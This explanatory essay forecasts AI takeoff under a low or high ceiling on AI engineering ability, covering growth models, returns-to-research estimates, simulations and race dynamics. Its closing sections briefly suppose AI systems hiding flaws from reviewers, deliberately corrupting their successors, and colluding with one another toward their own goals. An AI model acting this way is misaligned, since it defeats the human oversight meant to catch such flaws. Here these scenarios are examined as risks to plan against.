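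Simulations might provide the missing practice, but their designers would need to know what counts as success. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product nobody has sold before.

A possible reply is that training in a data centre could give AI a superhuman ability to learn, so that it could master each new field after a little practice. Reed answers that developers couldn't choose the best way of learning without testing it on varied real problems. This is a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't show that the AI would need as much practice as people do. The argument is also much stronger for fields that are hard to simulate. Engineers can simulate the forces on a bridge because they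 know the relevant physics, but they can't simulate a human body or a market nearly as well.

Design can take up very little of a project's time. For example, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
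| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Final trial, up to the main result | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| US emergency authorisation | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have made the project less than 1% faster. In the final trial, researchers gave about 30,000 volunteers two injections four weeks apart, with half the volunteers receiving a placebo, and then waited for people to catch Covid-19. By the time of the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. A perfect vaccine would have reduced the 11 to zero, but the people in the placebo group would not have fallen ill any sooner.

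Knowledge can replace some trials, though. The design took only two days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. In 2022 US regulators authorised updated versions of the vaccine without waiting for another trial to count infections. They relied partly on antibody measurements, which they could interpret using the earlier trials' results.

Better judgement could also prevent many failed trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. A designer who could reliably identify in advance the drugs that would succeed could produce perhaps ten times as many useful drugs with the same money and volunteers. But each drug would still need years of trials, so in medicine a much better engineer might greatly increase the number of advances without making any one of them arrive much sooner.

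### Telling a bottleneck from a ceiling

When experiments are slow, a more able AI system may do no better than a less able one, so a shortage of experiments can look like a ceiling on ability. One way to tell the two apart would be to give an older and a newer system many more experiments. Both would probably do better in either case. But if the newer system pulled ahead, it was already more able, and the shortage had kept that from showing. If the two stayed level however many experiments they had, ability had probably stopped improving.

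*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested whether more computing power would improve an AI agent's research by rerunning the agent on eight topics with much faster chips. The average score that an automated reviewer gave its papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that poor experiment design was holding the agent back, not a lack of computing power. There were only three attempts per topic, and the reviewer rated AI-written papers more generously than people did. Still, the result shows that a shortage of computing power isn't always to blame when AI research goes badly.

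*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems instead of human researchers to reduce the cost. But results from small budgets might be misleading if the important ideas have to be tested on the largest models. Few organisations could afford to repeat the experiment at that scale.

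Comparing fields would also help. A general ceiling on ability should appear even in mathematics and programming, where AI can often check an idea within seconds. If AI kept improving there but stalled in medicine, slow trials would be a more likely explanation than a general ceiling, although medicine could have a lower ceiling of its own.

Even within one field, progress can stall because AI is improving only part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two parts that each use half of the computation. If AI reduces one part's computation to almost nothing, the algorithm becomes only about twice as efficient. Someone who measured only the total would then see progress stop, but measuring the parts separately would show whether AI was still improving the one it was working on.

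## Could AI progress accelerate even under a low ceiling?

If the ceiling is low, no AI engineer will ever be much better than the best human engineer, but AI companies could still run more AI engineers each year, and run them faster. Some of these engineers would work on reducing the computing power needed to run AI. Each reduction would let the same chips run more engineers, who could look for further reductions. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly reductions get harder to find.

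### From better software to more researchers

Ord sets out the mathematics, starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, that percentage falls as technology advances.

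So a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even steady exponential growth. Jones argued that modern economies had grown steadily because better technology also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI software could supply researchers much more directly. Let A be the efficiency of the software, and suppose that AI does all the research. As before, the total amount of AI labour is L = C × A, where C is computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

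rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, only the last term can change. Progress then accelerates when λ is greater than β, because every improvement in the software raises the growth rate, and slows down when λ is smaller than β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and if the two values are swapped, each takes 15% longer than the one before.

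This would be Ord's labour explosion, since no researcher becomes more able. Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency would become infinite on a particular date if λ were greater than β. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. The equation could still describe a long period of growth before some limit applies.

The equation also assumes that every improvement starts to help immediately. But it takes time to turn a discovery into a working AI researcher, and Ord shows that growth can't race towards infinity unless this "generation time" shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take months. Better software can shorten training too, and might shorten it more under a low ceiling. Companies usually use more efficient training to build a more able system, but if nobody could build one, they could use the whole gain to finish sooner.

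### How fast do the savings get harder to find?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition for acceleration with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The model happens to assume a strict ceiling, because every AI researcher writes one paper a month and nothing can make it more productive. The papers only reduce the compute each researcher needs, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers that can run on the same chips. The table shows two versions of the model, which differ in how many papers each new doubling requires.

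| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Months | Papers needed, if it rises by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Whether progress speeds up depends on whether each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If each takes three times as many, progress slows down. If each takes one and a half times as many, the doublings come faster and faster, and an infinite number of them would fit into eight months.

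Eth and Davidson summarise this with the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation this is λ divided by β, and progress accelerates if that ratio is above one. We can estimate it from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most estimates come from Epoch AI.

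| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logical conditions (SAT) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figures are rough. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and the last row just compares a typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. For AI software as a whole, Eth and Davidson guess that the returns are between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments.

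Even the lower range is probably too high for a world with a low ceiling. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate, plausibly by a factor of two, because new AI systems do things better as well as more cheaply. If AI researchers can't get any better, that increase no longer applies. Removing all of it would leave a range of about 0.25 to 1, and only the top of that range reaches the dividing line.

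Progress that slows down can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in less than a year, so a company could run about 30 times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

The size of the initial workforce also matters. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected that number to reach millions within a few years. But the first AI systems to match human experts may do so only by thinking for a very long time. If they needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

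### Can numbers replace quality?

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is hard to believe, because hiring more students may not help if none of them can think of the right experiment.

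There is some evidence that AI agents have this problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two leading human contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, but even in runs that cost more than $10,000, they were better value than people for at most about the first $3,000 of spending.

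Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't bring twice the gain. METR's explanation is that agents are like apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They pick those apples quickly and cheaply, but a second picker of the same height finds them already gone. The test is rough, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs and METR thinks its agents ran too many. METR also expects that agents will eventually stop falling behind people as budgets grow.

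What a million copies of an AI could achieve under a low ceiling depends on where the ceiling is. If AI levelled off at the ability of a first-year student, they might achieve very little. If it levelled off at Radford's ability, a company would have a million researchers as good as he is, who could find any idea that he could. They might never have ideas that are beyond any human, but AI has already improved enormously without such ideas. A ceiling near the best humans would therefore allow roughly the progress that people would eventually have made, in much less time.

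Davidson accepts that average researchers may be unable to match a genius, however many of them there are, but thinks a model can still convert researchers' quality into an equivalent number of researchers by using comparisons between people who are close in ability. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation better has the same effect as tripling their number, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation has the same effect, researchers five standard deviations better would make progress 7.6 times as fast. In the model, they would count as 243 times as many researchers, although 243 times as many ordinary researchers might not achieve the same thing.

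This method requires a model in which adding researchers keeps helping, however many there already are. Davidson admits that this is extremely unrealistic for literal copies, but considers it reasonable when most of the "copies" stand for better minds. That defence fails under a low ceiling, because once AI reaches the ceiling, every additional researcher in the model is just another copy. A model calibrated this way will therefore probably overestimate the speed of progress.

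### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's own model avoids the problem with the students by dividing AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The tasks depend on one another, so doing a lot of one can't fully make up for neglecting another.

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. If it becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour stays the same. An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means that the returns to research must be above one for each.

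Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. AI software has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

The estimate of capability returns uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above one.

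Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above one | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Three of the four estimates in the model put the annual gain at 2.5 to 3.2 times. The fourth, by Gundlach and colleagues, includes only improvements that don't depend on the scale of training, which totaled just 2.6 times over 11 years. If that is the right figure for a company with a fixed stock of chips, an explosion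 is very unlikely.

We can use the model to see what a ceiling would do. Suppose AI becomes so efficient that its labour is practically unlimited, but there are some research tasks it can never do. The most research that people and AI can then produce, compared with the same people working alone, is

1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The middle column uses Tadepalli's main assumption about σ, and the right-hand column assumes that no task can replace any other.

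| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research, σ = 0.61 | Maximum research, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 62 times | 5 times |
| 90% | about 370 times | 10 times |
| 95% | about 2,200 times | 20 times |
| 99% | about 130,000 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No maximum | No maximum |

If a ceiling leaves even 1% of research tasks beyond AI, total research can't exceed a fixed multiple of what people could do alone. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would eventually slow. The ceiling would prevent an explosion in the strict sense, though an enormous burst of progress could come first.

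If the ceiling is above the level needed for every task, the capability condition no longer matters, and an explosion requires only that efficiency returns exceed one, as they did in 56% of the simulations. A ceiling at the level of the best humans would be high enough, because people already do every task in AI research. But AI would have to reach that level at all of them. If it matched the best researchers at writing code but remained worse at judging proposals, that weakness could slow the research as a whole.

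Even a ceiling high enough for AI to do every task could reduce the efficiency returns. Tadepalli counts doing a task better as a gain in efficiency, reasoning that doing it very well is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. A low ceiling would rule out some of these gains. If returns were 1.07, a reduction of about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It assumes that AI never fully automates research, and some of its growth rates come from different periods. It also omits an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, but a low ceiling would rule that out anyway.

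### Three companies with the same computing power

These models predict whether progress would accelerate, but not how large the initial jump would be when AI researchers replace human ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) addresses that question with three hypothetical companies that each have a different amount of time to work on AI but use the same total computing power.

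| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All typical of a leading AI company | A mixture, as at a leading AI company that hired quickly | All as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

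AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year at a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. None of them is better than the best human researchers, so the scenario illustrates a low ceiling well.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that if having slower, fewer and less able researchers would slow progress that much, having faster, more numerous and more able ones should speed it up by a similar amount. They expect AutomatedCorp to improve its algorithms at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

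The comparison may not be symmetrical. A farmer who loses most of the water for a wheat field will lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual amount of water would hardly help. AI companies may similarly have about the right number of researchers for their chips. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, so today's balance between researchers and chips is unlikely to be special. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the number of experiments near the largest scale, which may be the real constraint, had not grown in the same way.

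Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our typical ones. Becoming like us would presumably help them a lot. Unless we have a specific reason to think that the benefits of more labour run out at our own level, we should expect a similar step beyond it to help us too. That seems a reasonable starting point, but we would still need to measure what extra labour does. Even if AutomatedCorp is 20 times as fast at first, it will speed up further only if its returns to research are above one.

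### More copies or faster ones?

A company can use better software to run more AI researchers, faster ones or more able ones. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests one possible mix of the three. For every tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency), a company might get 3 times as many AI researchers, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. Redwood Research describes these numbers as speculative.

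It starts with 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million people nearly as good as the best human researchers. Its median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation. There would then be 20 million AI researchers working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to four billion people, and they would be about six standard deviations better than the best human.

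Under a low ceiling, the company would not gain the six standard deviations in ability. It could instead use all of the same millionfold improvement for copies and speed, which might give it the equivalent of a trillion top researchers. But getting there would probably take longer than a year, because the researchers doing the work would not become more able along the way.

Most of those trillion researchers might add very little. To allow for duplicated effort, Greenblatt and Lifland use a λ of about 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 people, but only 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. A million times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast with a λ of 0.7, but only 63 times as fast with a λ of 0.3.

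A falling λ could also stop the acceleration. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.4, the same as the estimate for image recognition. If λ drops to 0.3 as the workforce grows, the returns drop to 0.6, and each doubling takes longer than the last. So an estimate based on a few thousand human researchers could be correct for them and still predict poorly what a few million copies would do.

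Faster thinking avoids much of this problem, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. If ability has a low ceiling, a company would therefore do better to make its researchers faster than to add more of them, as far as its chips allow. But faster researchers would spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

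## How does the height of the ceiling change takeoff?

An intelligence explosion that is heading for a ceiling slows down before it gets there. Ord illustrates this with the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that is running out of space:

rate of improvement in A = k × A × (1 − A / K)

Here A is the AI's ability, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate without a ceiling. When A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and ability grows exponentially. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and so does progress.

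Suppose one copy of an AI starts out as good as one top human engineer and, without a ceiling, would become twice as good every month. The table shows how many top engineers that copy would be worth over time.

| Month | Ceiling at 3 | Ceiling at 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 2.95 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 506 | 1,024 |
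| 13 | 3.0 | 891 | 8,192 |

The AI gets 90% of the way to the low ceiling in about 4 months and to the high one in about 13. So a ceiling more than 300 times as high takes only about three times as long to reach, and each further tenfold increase adds a little over three months.

A low ceiling therefore makes takeoff much smaller and shorter, but hardly slower at the start. An AI that begins a third of the way to its ceiling does grow at only two thirds of the full rate, but after a month it has reached 1.5 instead of 2, a difference that would be hard to detect with our rough measures of ability. So we could infer little from a fast start about how far takeoff will go. Ord makes the related point that nobody can confirm or rule out unlimited growth by measuring the returns over a limited period.

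### The time one round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, as each new model helps to develop the next. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and plan its work, in seconds. But the fast rounds change only a small part of the system, so the improvements they can make soon run out if the slow parts stay the same.

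Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a simple case in 1985. If AI does the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. But suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each one after that takes a month. Computers are 32 times as fast after just under four years, and from then on their speed doubles every month, which is extremely quick but still ordinary exponential growth.

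Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely, and describes the phases that might follow. At first people do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth is steadily exponential again, but faster than at the start. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and levels off.

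With a low ceiling on ability, some of these phases might hardly exist. If each round doubled an AI's ability, it would reach a ceiling of 3 times its starting level in the second round and a ceiling of 1,000 times in the tenth. The low-ceiling takeoff might consist of only two new models, and ability could stop rising before AI had taken over much of the research. The number of copies could still grow through all the phases, because the software that runs them might have much more room for improvement than their ability.

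### How much room is left in AI software?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate that room in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally good AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software. The ceiling is the most ability any software could get from a given amount of computing power.

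One estimate of the distance to the ceiling has two steps. The first compares human learning with AI training. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ calculations, and the estimate uses a guess of about 10²⁸ for training the first AI able to do all AI research. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude more efficient, with a range of two to six. The second step lists ways in which learning could become more efficient than a human's.

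| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Less time spent learning irrelevant things | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
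| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low estimates multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. Together, the two steps put the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they count each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress at the recent pace.

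The simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and three more to get from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

None of the simulations includes a ceiling closer than six orders of magnitude. The next table applies the same formulas to closer ceilings as well, with every other input at its median.

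| Distance to the ceiling | Time to make the first half-year of progress | Progress in the first 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.5 months | 1 year |
| 3 orders | 1.4 months | 2.4 years |
| 6 orders | 1.4 months | 3.4 years |
| 11 orders | 1.4 months | 4.4 years |
| 16 orders | 1.4 months | 5.2 years |

As in the logistic example, the ceiling makes almost no difference to the start of takeoff. In the top row, software reaches the ceiling in just under four months and then stops improving. Someone who thinks AI software will already be nearly as good as it can be by then should therefore reject the 60% figure, whatever they think about the other inputs.

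The distance to the ceiling matters surprisingly little in the lower rows because the model assumes that returns to research fall by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the ceiling. In the median case, returns start at 1.2, so they drop below one, and progress begins to slow, a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. If returns stayed high until software was close to the ceiling, a distant ceiling would allow far more progress in the first year.

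In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that it contained no evidence about the limits that determine its result. The reader asked why a fundamentally better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly restrict the size of the gain. The reader also worried that the formal model would make the forecast seem better supported than it is.

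Davidson agreed that this was the least grounded of the estimates. It came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and he said the true range was probably wider, which would make very large explosions more likely. But he maintained that the paper did have some evidence. The returns to research may already be below one, in which case the explosion would be small wherever the ceiling was. Ten orders of magnitude is also more than the total efficiency gain in many technologies so far, so the returns could well drop below one along the way. Readers can also check some of the estimates themselves, such as how little data a brain receives for its size.

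The reader seems right about the ceiling, and Davidson seems right about the rest of the forecast. The list gives good reasons to think that AI can learn more efficiently than humans, but the numbers for most items are guesses. More efficient learning is also not the same as greater engineering ability. All seven improvements could be real and still bring AI to the level of the best engineers at a much lower cost, without taking it much further.

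Forethought's picture of what a millionfold gain in effective compute, or six years of progress, would bring resembles Redwood Research's. A company would go from 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one, a lead that a low ceiling would rule out.

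### Milestones above the best humans

The AI Futures Project, which produced the taste curve described earlier, divides takeoff into milestones. The table gives the definitions from its *AI Futures Model* (2025), and the right-hand column applies the low-ceiling claim to them.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Possible under a low ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding at a leading AI company | Yes |
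| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research there, with taste equal to the top researcher's | Yes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with twice the top researcher's lead over the median | No |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top experts | Yes |
| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with twice the best humans' lead over the median professional | No |

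Under the low-ceiling claim, AI would fall just short of the third milestone. The claim allows AI to get about ten times as much from each experiment as the top human. On the simple taste curve, a superintelligent researcher would get about 14 times as much, or 16 times with the figure that Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, adopted in 2026. Someone who put the ceiling at thirty times would expect AI to pass this milestone and stop improving soon afterwards.

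In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of the automated coder, and a 60% chance within three years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives median dates for the automated coder of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Lifland explained on the AI Futures Project's blog that, in the model, getting from the automated coder to superintelligence takes one year with Kokotajlo's median settings, and 1.75 years if AI's research taste improves as slowly as Lifland expected.

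Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating the training that each software improvement needs before it can help. This training is a large part of Ord's generation time, and including it made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves, which has the opposite effect. The newer forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can.

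If the ceiling is below superintelligence, the forecasts for the automated coder could still be right, but superintelligence would never arrive. The model includes a limit on intelligence, but its creators say the limit usually has little effect on how long superintelligence takes, presumably because they set it well above that level. The forecasts therefore mostly assume a high ceiling. If Lifland gave no weight to a low ceiling in the 60% estimate, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of one should lower the estimate to 42% (70% of 60%).

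An older forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long human researchers would need for each step beyond the human level if they had no help from AI and no additional chips. The estimates show how unsure Kokotajlo and Lifland were about these steps.

| Step | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, if any time is needed | 1.5 to 10 years |
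| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |

A step that would take a million years is nearly a soft ceiling. The forecast still put superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder, because it assumed superintelligent researchers would make progress 250 times as fast as people alone. Under a low ceiling, that faster progress would have to come from the number and speed of AI researchers.

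### A rival seven months behind

The height of the ceiling also affects how much it matters to be first. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones. The table adds a second developer to the logistic example, which starts the same takeoff seven months later. It shows how many times as able the leader's AI would be as the second developer's.

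| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's advantage, ceiling at 3 | Leader's advantage, ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 times | 114 times |
| 10 | 1.2 times | 64 times |
| 13 | 1.03 times | 15 times |
| 16 | None | 3 times |
| 20 | None | 1.1 times |

If the ceiling is high, a seven-month lead becomes an enormous advantage that lasts most of a year. The leader might use that time to break into its rival's computers or secure most of the world's chips, and the rival might then never catch up. Ord warns that such a widening gap would make it more likely that one developer ends up with everything.

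Under the low ceiling, the leader's AI is never more than three times as able as its rival's, and a few months later there is almost no difference. The contest would depend mainly on chips. A developer with ten times as much computing power could run ten times as many AI engineers, all about as good as its rival's, and the rival couldn't make up for the smaller number by building better ones. A government that wanted to stay ahead would have more reason to control the supply of chips and less reason to guard the design of its best model.

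Having several developers at about the same level is safer in some ways, since none could easily overpower all the others. But a developer with a large lead could stop for a few months to test its systems without losing that lead. Developers who are level may each be afraid to stop first, and there are more of them who might make a serious mistake.

### Who can check the work?

If AI engineers are only slightly better than the best people, a good human engineer could understand their designs given enough time, but there would be too much work for a few people to check. A company with a million AI engineers working at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people. Even if a person could check a hundred hours of that work in one hour, the company would need 100,000 reviewers to check it all.

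It could use AI reviewers instead, which a low ceiling would make easier. Once a trusted AI had reached the ceiling, it would be about as able as any new system it had to check. Under a high ceiling, the newest AI would often be far more able than any system people had had time to test. The reviewers might be unable to understand its designs, and it might be able to hide flaws from them.

Computer-checked proof avoids this problem where people can state exactly what they want. Experts could hardly follow the outline of the Riemann proof, but software checked every line. There is no such check for whether a drug is safe or a new kind of reactor is worth building. People would have to rely on tests instead, and a much more able designer could foresee what the tests would miss.

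AI reviewers may not be trustworthy, whether the ceiling is low or high. Ord points out that when AI systems build their successors, a single system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. Reviewers from the same line of systems might share those goals. A low ceiling makes it easier to find a capable enough reviewer, but it doesn't help with finding a trustworthy one.

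### Would new technologies arrive suddenly?

If the ceiling is high, a technology could appear with very little warning. An AI that learned far more than people do from each experiment might need only a few prototypes, and human experts might not recognise what it was working towards. Molecular assemblers are a possible example, because chemists disagree about whether anyone could build one and would therefore struggle to judge how close a much better engineer was to succeeding.

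With a low ceiling, AI engineers would mostly have to take the same steps people would have taken. Experts could list many of the likely inventions in advance and watch for their early stages. The inventions might still come very fast. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress. At that rate, the six years of progress from GPT-2 to o3 would take about seven months.

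The height of the ceiling would matter less in fields with slow experiments, such as vaccine development. The most sudden changes would probably come in software, including hacking tools, because a new program can spread worldwide as soon as it is written.

### Why a low ceiling is not enough

A takeoff that ends at the level of the best human engineers could still be very dangerous, since human engineers developed the first nuclear weapons in a few years. A government or company with a million AI engineers of that quality, all following the same orders, would be far more powerful than any organisation today. So would the AI engineers themselves, if they had their own goals and worked together.

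A low ceiling also leaves little time to react. In the logistic example, most of AI's improvement comes in the first four months, less time than most governments need to pass a law. There would be less change to deal with, but it might be over before people began to respond. Ord expects a faster pace to help the research that creates risks more than it helps safety research, careful discussion within companies and other work that reduces them. These problems could arise even if AI never became much more able than people.

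Once AI reached a low ceiling, however, safety researchers could study systems that changed more slowly, and could expect what they learned from mistakes with one generation to apply to the next. Under a high ceiling, each generation might be able to do dangerous things that the previous one could not. A low ceiling would help in this way only if the world got through the first few months without a disaster.

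The height of the ceiling also affects which rules would work. Ord's suggestions include limiting how much AI may improve each month, requiring pauses when it reaches certain levels of ability, and making companies report their generation times. A high ceiling would leave many levels at which to pause, but under a low one there might be only one or two new models between the human level and the top, so the first pause would have to come before takeoff began. Once AI reached the ceiling, a limit on ability would have no effect, and governments would need to limit how many copies a company could run and what it could use them for.
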